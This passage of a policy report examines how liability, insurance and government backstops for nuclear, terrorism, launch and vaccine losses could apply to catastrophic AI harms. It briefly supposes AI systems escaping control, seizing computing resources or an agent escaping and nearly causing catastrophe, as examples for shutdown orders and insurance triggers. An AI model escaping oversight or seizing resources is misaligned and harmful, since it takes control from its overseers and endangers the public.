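Shutdown orders need more judgement, because a model's escape can be trivial or extremely dangerous. Congress could limit that judgement by requiring quick court review and making the orders expire soon, as it did with emergency grid orders, which last 15 days at a time. Fixed numbers are best suited to payments, which can usually wait for a reliable estimate of losses. The American terrorism insurance backstop pays only if officials certify an attack as terrorism, but a scheme for AI could pay once losses passed a set total. It would need a rule for when to add linked attacks together, or insurers and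 the government could spend years arguing over whether ten attacks counted as one.

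## Schemes that divide catastrophic losses between companies and states

Congress has already passed laws on who pays for losses that private insurers would not fully cover from nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks, commercial rocket launches and injuries caused by routine vaccines. Each time, companies had left the market or were threatening to, and Congress kept them in it by limiting what they could lose. The laws differ considerably in who pays the rest.

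### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, so under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 the federal government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced most of that promise with a pool that reactor owners fund. The federal government still indemnifies some small reactors, such as those at universities.

The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* currently requires the operator of a large nuclear reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, which since 2024 has meant $500 million per site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute a "deferred premium". The statute limits this to $95.8 million per reactor before inflation, and adjustments had raised the limit to about $158 million by late 2023.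 Owners pay it in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor.

With about 95 reactors in the pool, the contributions would come to about $15 billion. A company with 20 reactors could owe almost $3.2 billion for an accident at another company's plant. If an owner can't pay, the nuclear regulator can guarantee the money and in return demand a claim on the reactor and its revenue, and the right to revoke the licence. If the instalments come in too slowly for the victims, the regulator can ask Congress for an advance, which the owners later repay with interest.

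Liability stops at that total. The statute does not require the government to pay losses above it, although summaries often say it does. It commits Congress to "thoroughly review" the accident and to take whatever action it decides is necessary for full and prompt compensation. The President must send Congress an estimate of the damage. Victims would have a strong political claim, but no law sets aside money for them, and a future Congress could vote for less than they lost. Congress also kept the option of taxing reactor owners to pay for the extra compensation.

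The pool has never had to pay. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began covering evacuated families' living costs within days and eventually paid about $71 million, well within the limit of the operator's own policy.

### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers bore about two-thirds of that. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from business policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though customers can decline it. The Treasury shares the largest losses.

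The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which helps run the scheme, gives the 2026 terms in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Before the Treasury pays, its Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Insured losses from certified attacks must also reach $200 million across the industry in a calendar year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its eligible premiums from the year before. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent. Neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for insured losses above $100 billion in a year.

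Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums faces $700 million of claims from a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury pays the other $400 million.

The Treasury can recover this money later through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. It must do so when insurers' own payments fall below a benchmark, $58.7 billion for 2026, and must then collect 140 percent of the amount it is required to recover. If insurers have paid more than the benchmark, the surcharge is optional.

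Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal terrorism insurance backstop. They earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, not counting premiums earned by insurers that companies set up to cover themselves. The Treasury has paid out nothing because no Secretary has ever certified an attack as an act of terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people, was not certified.

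### Rocket launches and vaccines

The Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss" for a commercial rocket launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The launch company must buy insurance for that amount, up to $500 million. In 1988 Congress added a layer of public funding above the insurance, worth up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion now. The money is available only if Congress votes for it. Above that layer, the launch company is liable again, but victims may recover little if the company can't pay. No claim has ever reached the public layer.

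A low estimate of losses moves risk from the company's insurer to the government. Congress's auditors warned in 2012 that the FAA was still using a 1988 figure of $3 million for each casualty.

The US vaccine scheme covers frequent small losses rather than a single large one. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine were driving manufacturers out of the US market. Congress responded in 1986 with a fund for injured people, financed, like the oil-spill fund, by a tax on the product. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they must go through the scheme before suing the manufacturer.

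| Scheme | What starts payment | Who pays first | What the public promises | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Claims against an operator | $500 million of insurance, then about $15 billion from reactor owners | Congress will consider more compensation | About $71 million for Three Mile Island, all from insurers |
| Terrorism | Certification, and $200 million of insured losses | Insurers' deductibles | 80 percent above the deductible, up to $100 billion of total losses a year | Nothing |
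| Rocket launch | Claims above the required insurance | Up to $500 million of insurance | Roughly $4 billion, if Congress votes for it | Nothing from the public layer |
| Vaccines | A listed injury, or proof that the vaccine caused it | A fund that vaccine taxes support | A special court to decide claims | About $5.6 billion |

### A $100 billion loss under two formulas

A nuclear accident that caused $100 billion of damage would use up the operator's $500 million policy almost at once. The reactor owners would then pay about $15 billion over more than six years. The remaining $84.5 billion would have no legal source of payment until Congress found one. (This leaves out a small surcharge for legal costs.)

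After a certified terrorist attack, the split between insurers and the Treasury depends on which insurers sold the affected policies. Eligible premiums were $327 billion in 2025, so deductibles across all insurers total $65.4 billion. If a $100 billion loss fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, they would pay those deductibles and a fifth of the remaining $34.6 billion. But if insurers with only a quarter of the premiums had sold all the affected policies, their deductibles would total about $16.4 billion, and the Treasury would pay two-thirds of the loss.

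| Who pays | Nuclear accident | Attack spread over all insurers | Attack on insurers with a quarter of premiums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's insurance, or insurers' deductibles | $0.5 billion | $65.4 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Reactor owners, or insurers' 20 percent share | $15.0 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Treasury | Nothing | $27.7 billion | $66.9 billion |
| No one, unless Congress acts | $84.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
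| Surcharge that the Treasury must collect later | None | None | $35.9 billion |

In the last column, insurers pay $33.1 billion of their own money, which is $25.6 billion below the $58.7 billion benchmark. The Treasury must collect 140 percent of that difference through the surcharge. That would still leave about $31 billion of its spending unrecovered unless it chose to collect more.

The terrorism formula applies only to insured losses, so a shop that declined terrorism cover, or whose customers stay away for a year, gets nothing. The nuclear pool pays members of the public who have claims against the operator, such as evacuated families, whether or not they have a policy. Neither formula deals with a loss much above $100 billion. If a terrorist attack caused $150 billion in insured losses, businesses that had paid for cover would still bear the last $50 billion.

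### Why most cyberattacks would not count

The Treasury clarified in 2021 that the terrorism scheme can cover losses under eligible cyber policies, but GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025) gives three reasons why a cyberattack would be difficult to certify. The attack must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and stealing or locking up data may be neither. It must be part of an effort to coerce the American population or government, but most ransomware gangs just want money. The damage must normally occur in the United States, which is hard to establish when an American company's files are on servers in another country.

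The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare would probably have failed the coercion test. NotPetya hit Merck as a side effect of an attack on Ukraine. The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker, so it could not have qualified. The American Academy of Actuaries told the Treasury that identifying the attackers could take a long time, which would leave insurers unsure whether the scheme applied.

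To test what would happen if it did certify such an attack, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The estimates total about $14.6 billion, of which $12.9 billion is cyber losses. The Treasury would pay about $4.8 billion and recover all of it through surcharges. So the formula can work for a large cyber loss, and the weak point is the definition of terrorism.

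### Renewal without a cyber scheme

TRIA was due to expire at the end of 2027. The House passed its own renewal bill in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies. U.S. Congress' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and finish it within 90 days. If information were lacking, the deadline could move to a year after the damage. These limits would help policyholders, who might otherwise wait indefinitely to learn whether they were covered. But they would apply only once the Secretary began a review, and the bill would not require the Secretary to begin one.

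The Senate's bill has no such deadlines. As introduced, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) extends the scheme to 2034, updates the dates for recoupment and does not change how the scheme treats cyberattacks. The House passed that version on December 8 and sent it to the President (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles insurance, said that the House reforms would go into the annual defence bill instead (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

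### A separate backstop for cyber losses

Several groups want a separate federal scheme for cyber losses. The most detailed plan in the Treasury's 2026 consultation came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* draws on work by Nick Leiserson, the critic of the federal cyber response fund.

Under the FDD plan, government payments would start when insured cyber losses across the industry passed a set total. No official would have to decide who was behind the attack or why. Each insurer would pay its own claims up to a set amount and a small share of those above it. The government would pay the rest, up to a cap, and recover its money through a surcharge on policies. Insurers that joined would have to share anonymised data about cyber incidents. The Treasury would set the amounts by regulation so that it could change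 them as the market developed.

FDD mainly argues that losses are correlated, since three operating systems run most desktop and laptop computers. It also points to the gap between the cost of malicious cyber activity, which the White House put at $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016, and the roughly $3 billion of claims from American insurers in 2023. The second argument is weaker because much of the gap comes from companies that don't buy cyber insurance. Cheaper policies might persuade some of them to buy it, but a backstop does nothing for those that stay uninsured.

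Opponents argue that the market doesn't need government support. State insurance regulators told the Treasury that cyber cover has not disappeared as terrorism cover did after 2001. Total American cyber premiums fell by about 7 percent in 2024, largely because prices fell, and a rating agency found that they grew by nearly 11 percent in 2025. These are signs that the market works for ordinary losses, but they are poor evidence about catastrophic ones, which many policies exclude or tightly limit.

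The FDD plan wouldn't remove those exclusions. It would cover only risks that insurers already accept, because FDD thinks the government should not force them to sell policies they can't price. A policyholder like Merck could still spend years in court over a war exclusion, because the government would share only the losses that the insurer had to pay. FDD wants insurers to narrow their exclusions, but its plan has no obvious way to make them do so.

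FDD had urged the Treasury to recommend such a scheme in its June 2026 report to Congress. The Federal Insurance Office listed the arguments on both sides, acknowledged a possible gap in protection against catastrophic cyber losses, and said it would keep monitoring the market. According to GAO, the Treasury had finished an initial assessment by March 2024 and decided to explore what form a federal response should take.

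### Triggers, private shares and conditions

All four schemes fix in advance what starts a payment, but they leave officials different amounts of discretion. Reactor owners must contribute when claims exceed the operator's insurance, which can be determined by arithmetic. Terrorism payments depend on how a Cabinet member, possibly under political pressure, judges an attacker's motives. FDD's proposed trigger is closer to the nuclear one, although someone would still have to decide which claims belonged to the same event or year.

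In the nuclear, terrorism and launch schemes, private companies pay first and can lose a large amount, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents or check their customers. The vaccine scheme is the exception, because every manufacturer pays the same tax per dose whatever its safety record, and the fund shields it from most lawsuits. Safety depends mainly on the regulators who approve and monitor the vaccines.

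The companies also accept conditions in return for public help. Reactor operators and launch companies need licences and must undergo safety inspections. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to every commercial customer in the lines of business the scheme covers, even in places where they would rather not. These conditions apply even when the government has paid nothing.

### The size of the subsidy

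A company receives a subsidy if it pays less for public protection than the protection is worth, even in years without an accident. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap on nuclear liability was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. A 1998 correction to their method reduced the figure to about $2 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident far worse than any American reactor has had.

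A 2014 RAND study found that the federal terrorism insurance scheme costs taxpayers little in years without an attack. After an attack like those so far, it would probably save them money, because uninsured victims would otherwise need federal disaster aid. This is a good argument for having some scheme, but it doesn't show that insurers should get their protection free. According to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, a House committee voted 49 to 2 in January 2026 to reject an amendment that would have raised insurers' share of losses and required a study of an annual fee.

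The Treasury's exercises also suggest that some companies benefit much more than others. Many large firms own a "captive" insurer, a subsidiary that insures the parent company. Captives collect about 5 percent of eligible premiums, so their deductibles are small. In an imagined attack on Newark, New Jersey, the Treasury paid $276 million of the captives' $408 million in losses, while the larger domestic insurers lost $560 million and received nothing.

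The captives' trade groups reply that captives insure riskier city sites that other insurers avoid. The Federal Insurance Office agrees, but finds that low deductibles usually explain the higher payments. Taxpayers would get their money back through the surcharge, but small businesses would help pay, through their insurance bills, for the losses of corporations large enough to own an insurer.

### Whether protected companies take less care

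The nuclear industry provides the best evidence that a shared pool can encourage caution. Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Each owner had a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because the pool required it to help pay for their accidents. But the Three Mile Island accident had just frightened the public and regulators, so the owners might well have set up the institute without the pool.

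Some government contractors have much more generous protection. The U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy to indemnify contractors whose work carries a nuclear risk, for up to $10 billion per accident before adjusting for inflation. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this supports safe practices and is cost-effective, but it was defending its own arrangement. A contractor that never pays for an accident has less financial reason to prevent one, though the department's power to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules partly makes up for this.

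Moral hazard matters far more for cyberattacks than for terrorism. Whether a cyberattack succeeds often depends on the customer's own security, while the owner of an office block can do little to stop a terrorist attack. FDD itself argues that cyber insurance has done little to improve security, partly because insurers seldom refuse a claim when a customer has misdescribed its defences.

GAO wants any federal cyber scheme to include steps against moral hazard, such as security requirements or rewards for stronger controls. FDD's plan keeps part of each loss with the insurer but sets no security standard for policyholders. Its data-sharing rule could show which defences work, but a company could still buy a policy without installing any of them.

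## Whether governments should stand behind AI developers

American law shields reactor owners, terrorism insurers and rocket companies from the largest losses, but it has no such scheme for AI developers. The argument for creating one is that an AI catastrophe could cost more than developers and insurers can pay, and the government would then pay much of the bill, whatever it had said beforehand. On this view, the government should promise protection now, while it can charge for it and set conditions, which is much harder in an emergency.

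### Whether private money would run out

Trout and colleagues expect a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurance markets without exceeding their capacity. For larger losses, they think governments would have to supply most of the cover. A developer with Anthropic's cash could add perhaps $100 billion of its own, while a start-up could add almost nothing, so the amount that can be paid without government help depends heavily on who is liable.

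Some experts think the worry is exaggerated, and there are good reasons to expect that businesses will be able to insure against everyday AI failures. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes, note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow as it did for cyber losses. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures see the warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. But this is weak evidence that insurers would cover a $100 billion loss, since cyber insurers still exclude or tightly limit catastrophes.

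Free government protection is a subsidy and can create moral hazard even if it never pays out. CSIS is therefore too generous when it replies that, if the optimists are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

### Whether the government would pay anyway

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry or help disaster victims. If so, taxpayers already carry the risk and get nothing in return.

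Governments have helped after some disasters and refused to help after others. California paid to clean the homes around Exide's plant, and Congress spent trillions of dollars on COVID-19 relief. Congress approved about $100 million for Flint's water system in December 2016, after FEMA had refused to pay for new pipes. But Albania refused to compensate its defrauded savers, and American officials let Lehman Brothers fail. Help tends to go to victims and customers more than to owners. For example, regulators protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but let its shareholders lose their money.

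A developer's shareholders can't count on a government rescue, which weakens the claim that developers already have free bailout insurance. Victims have more reason to expect help. If a model shut down hospitals across the country and its developer went bankrupt, it is hard to imagine Congress doing nothing.

### What a promise buys

In return for promising to stand behind an AI developer, a government could demand security measures, disclosure and regular payments. Trout and colleagues suggest it could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or hacking. Insurers could use these scores, which no private evaluator could produce, to set prices.

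But governments often don't charge for this kind of backing, even when they could. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. When the government did charge reactor operators for indemnity, it set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. Trout points out that the only precaution this fee could reward was choosing a smaller reactor.

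A government can also set rules without first promising money. Senator Schiff's bill would require approval before a model's release and would not pay developers. Companies may accept inspections more readily as part of a bargain, as they did with nuclear power. But electric utilities had refused to build reactors until someone limited their losses, and AI developers have made no such threat. Anthropic raised a record sum weeks after warning investors that its insurance might not cover a catastrophe.

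Tran adds that public spending on private technological risk is hard to justify unless the technology clearly provides a public good, as vaccines do. The case for a bargain may be stronger for businesses that use AI. CSIS expects many of them to slow or stop their use of it if insurers exclude AI from their policies, so a backstop for insurers might achieve more than one for developers.

Someone would also have to check that developers meet any conditions. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before 2008. In AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. CSIS answers that verifiers would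 need a public licence, and that Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

### Capping what a developer owes

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a bargain close to the nuclear one for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would owe damages even if it had been careful, nobody else would be liable, and a cap would limit the total. Developers would have to carry insurance for these claims.

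Trout answers the objection that a cap encourages carelessness by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. Requiring a firm to insure against losses beyond its own assets can still make a safeguard worth buying, as it did for the firm with assets of 10.

In 2024, Trout suggested that a liability cap much above $200 billion would mostly discourage development without making developers more careful. But Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its share sale, so a $200 billion cap would now protect most of its value from victims' claims. To have the effect Trout wants, the cap for the richest developers would have to exceed $1 trillion, which nobody could insure.

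Even so, a cap combined with strict liability can be tougher on a developer than present law. If victims of a $100 billion accident had only a one in ten chance of proving negligence, the developer would pay $10 billion on average. Under Trout's rule, it would owe the full $100 billion.

Trout also expects compulsory insurance to correct a "winner's curse", in which the developers that get ahead are those that most underestimate the danger. A premium due this year affects a budget more reliably than a possible lawsuit in ten years. But Trout later warned against a broad requirement to insure all kinds of AI harm, because competing insurers would underprice coverage for rare disasters.

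### Layers of payment

CSIS would adapt the layers of the nuclear scheme. Private companies would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry pool would pay an amount in the low tens of billions, and the federal government would pay for losses above that. CSIS credits these figures to Trout and colleagues, who call the proportions in their diagram illustrative.

Suppose five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally and one of them caused a $100 billion loss. That developer would pay $4.5 billion, its rivals $16 billion and taxpayers $79.5 billion. If the accident had a 1 percent chance each year, a safeguard that prevented it would be worth $1 billion a year to society. It would be worth the same to a developer that could pay the whole loss and was certain to be held liable, but only $45 million a year to a developer under the scheme.

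The nuclear amounts therefore suit an electric utility much better than a company with $131 billion in cash. Congress could make the private share grow with a developer's wealth. It could also pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the developer, as the oil spill fund does.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the scheme but hold it back until a national incident database provides data on AI losses. The law would also have to define which model failures count, how large the combined loss must be and who certifies it. A definition based on model failure could leave out a cyberattack in which the model did what the criminals wanted.

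### A fee for every training run

Trout's other 2024 proposal addresses losses that no insurer would accept. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, in return for public cover. Size would be measured in "effective compute", which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used them.

The fee would depend on the danger. If experts put the chance that a model would cause a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. A safeguard that halved their estimate would save the developer $50 million.

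A yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the estimates. To encourage honesty, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 10 percent of the group will call a risk high and 30 percent do, those who called it high earn a reward. People tend to expect others to share their opinion, so an honest answer has the best chance of being more common than predicted, provided most other respondents are honest too.

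Developers would still want to play down the danger. Trout would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, make sure that most respondents were independent, and fine anyone who colluded. Trials have so far matched the theory, but Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The greater weakness is that the fee might not reflect how careful a developer is. Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing. If the fee depended only on that, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one using the same amount of computing, which is close to Trout's own complaint about reactor fees. To avoid this, the experts surveyed would have to judge each developer's safeguards separately, and most outside experts know little about them.

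The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that many developers support. Under the formula Trout recommends, if ten developers gave $1 million each, the government would bring the project's total to $100 million, but if one developer gave $10 million, the government would add nothing. This addresses each company's reluctance to pay for research that helps its rivals.

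### Insurance owned by rivals

Developers could also insure one another through a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

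The nuclear industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the industry's inspection institute. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by sending its ignored warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator.

In a mutual insurer with five equal members, a developer pays only a fifth of the cost of its own accident, so it has less direct incentive to prevent one. The mutual works only if inspections and higher premiums make up for that lost incentive. Members have good reason to inspect one another strictly because they share the cost of accidents, but a developer may not want rivals looking at its unreleased models. Five members would also spread the risk far less widely than the roughly 95 reactors that share the nuclear risk, and one public panic could damage all five at once.

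Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a compulsory scheme in which rival developers pay whatever a bankrupt one can't. This would leave more money for victims and might slow the race between companies, since each could lose money if another cut corners. But it would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a competitor it had no power to stop, unless the law let developers set standards for one another.

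### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could take some of the risk instead by buying catastrophe bonds from a company. They receive high yearly payments but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), by Reti and Weil, proposes them for AI.

Reti and Weil assume investors in the bonds would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would demand yearly payments of 10 to 14 percent because the risk is unfamiliar. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 5 percent of a $100 billion loss.

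Each developer's payments would depend partly on an independent safety index, so a safer company would pay less. The scheme's effects also depend on what triggers a payout. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model seizing computing resources, would be fast, but the scheme might pay out for the wrong event. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame but makes each developer's own conduct matter less.

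A rich developer would have little reason to take part unless the law required it, because $10 million a year would buy $70 million to $100 million of cover, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's cash. The bonds would be more useful for revealing what investors think of the risk. Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But Trout and colleagues warn that investors might refuse only because they couldn't understand the risk.

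| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays beyond that | Why a developer would take care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trout's capped liability | The developer and its insurer, up to the cap | A government scheme, for risks nobody can insure | Strict liability, premiums and inspections |
| Trout's indemnity | The government, with fees from developers | Nobody | A lower fee, if the survey notices |
| CSIS's layers | Private companies, then the industry pool | The federal government | A limited share of its own losses |
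| Developers' mutual | All members | Governments, if they add a backstop | Pressure and inspection by rivals |
| Reti and Weil's bonds | Investors, up to what they put in | The developer | Payments that depend on a safety index |

### The Treasury's refusal

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI labs a "blank check on liability" and that holding them responsible was the best way to make them safe (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). A week later he ruled out a "liability shield", blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*, 2026).

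Bessent said the labs were asking for this exemption, which was only partly true. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, which is different from protection against victims' claims. OpenAI had previously supported an Illinois bill that would have limited liability for harm from AI.

President Trump and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have also preferred existing law to new rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites legal experts who say current product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak to cover AI agents. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, or how it should share liability with the business using its model. If victims can't win a case under these laws, refusing developers a liability shield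 doesn't help them much.

In October, the administration's AI task force warned developers of unspecified consequences for late reports. In November, officials instead advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that companies would report serious incidents, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*.

The advice doesn't directly contradict Bessent, because it concerned action by regulators, and a hospital could still sue. But Bessent expects the fear of punishment to make companies safer, while the task force thinks it makes them hide incidents. Both can be right, because a company that fears liability has a reason to prevent an accident and, once one has happened, a reason to keep quiet. Congress could encourage both prevention and reporting by offering lighter penalties for prompt reports while leaving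 victims' claims intact.

Bessent's position rules out Trout's cap, but not compulsory insurance, a mutual insurer or bonds, because these leave developers responsible. It also doesn't settle what happens when a developer runs out of money. His department already runs a backstop for terrorism insurers, and it would probably help decide whether to pay victims of an AI catastrophe.

### Losses nobody has seen

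To design a backstop, governments need to estimate losses that have never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying the terrorism insurance scheme's yearly exercises, one of which imagined an attack on Virginia data centres. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

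All but the smallest insurers must take part in the terrorism insurance scheme. By one estimate, more than 700 did so in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise by Lloyd's. The scheme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might spread much further than a terrorist attack, but argue that many losses, such as those from a large cyberattack, would resemble ones that insurers already study.

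The proposal is cheap enough to be worth trying, but the exercises estimate only how much a given disaster would cost, not how likely it is. For a $50 billion disaster, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would justify a charge of $50 million, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 would justify $500,000. Trout's survey would address the likelihood, though with much weaker evidence. An exercise limited to insured losses could also mislead Congress, because the total would shrink as insurers excluded AI, even if the damage stayed the same.

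### Victims in other countries

A harmed person may live in a country with no AI developer, few insurers and a poor government, as with Tran's medical chatbot in Southeast Asia. They have to work out which country's courts will hear the case, which law applies and whether an American court would enforce the result. Even in rich Australia, a mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go ahead.

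An American backstop could leave foreign victims worse off. Suppose the law capped a developer's liability at $200 billion after a disaster that cost $400 billion, half of it abroad. If all victims shared the money in proportion to their losses, each would recover half. If Americans were paid first, foreign victims would get nothing. The main nuclear liability treaties forbid discrimination by nationality, but Congress would face pressure to pay American voters first.

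Vaccine injury compensation is a partial precedent. During the pandemic, the COVAX programme set up a no-fault fund for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious injuries from the vaccines it supplied, and financed the fund with a levy of 10 cents per dose. AI developers could pay a similar levy on their revenue. But COVAX knew who had received its vaccines, and victims of AI could be harder to identify because a person harmed by an AI-run fraud or cyberattack may never have used the model.

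Tran doubts that rival governments would agree on a worldwide scheme, and one without the United States and China would leave out most leading developers. Individual countries could require companies to show proof of insurance before selling there. A country with a large market could probably insist on this, but companies might stop serving a smaller one. Such a rule also wouldn't cover people using a freely downloadable model.

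### When nobody could pay

Some catastrophes would also exceed what governments can pay. A small country could be unable to cover a loss that the United States could borrow to cover. After human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, and Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof too in that case.

Bessent's refusal to shield developers from liability would not help after an "extinction-level event", because no court would survive to enforce it. He was responding to claims of a 10 percent chance of such an event. Lawmakers could still make developers pay beforehand. Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. If an agent escaped, caused $1 million of damage and nearly caused a catastrophe, the award would reflect the catastrophe. Trout objects that this may violate constitutional limits on punitive damages,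 and that juries would be guessing at the probabilities. Companies might also find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to become safer.

Trout's fee avoids the courts, but setting it still requires guessing the chance of a catastrophe. At the American health department's value of $14.1 million per life, eight billion lives come to about $113,000 trillion. If a training run had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the fee would be about $113 billion, most of the cash that Anthropic held in mid-2026. No one can measure a chance that small, and a tenfold error would decide whether the developer could afford the run. Setting a fee that large effectively decides whether to allow the training, and a regulator can make that decision without promising to pay for anything.
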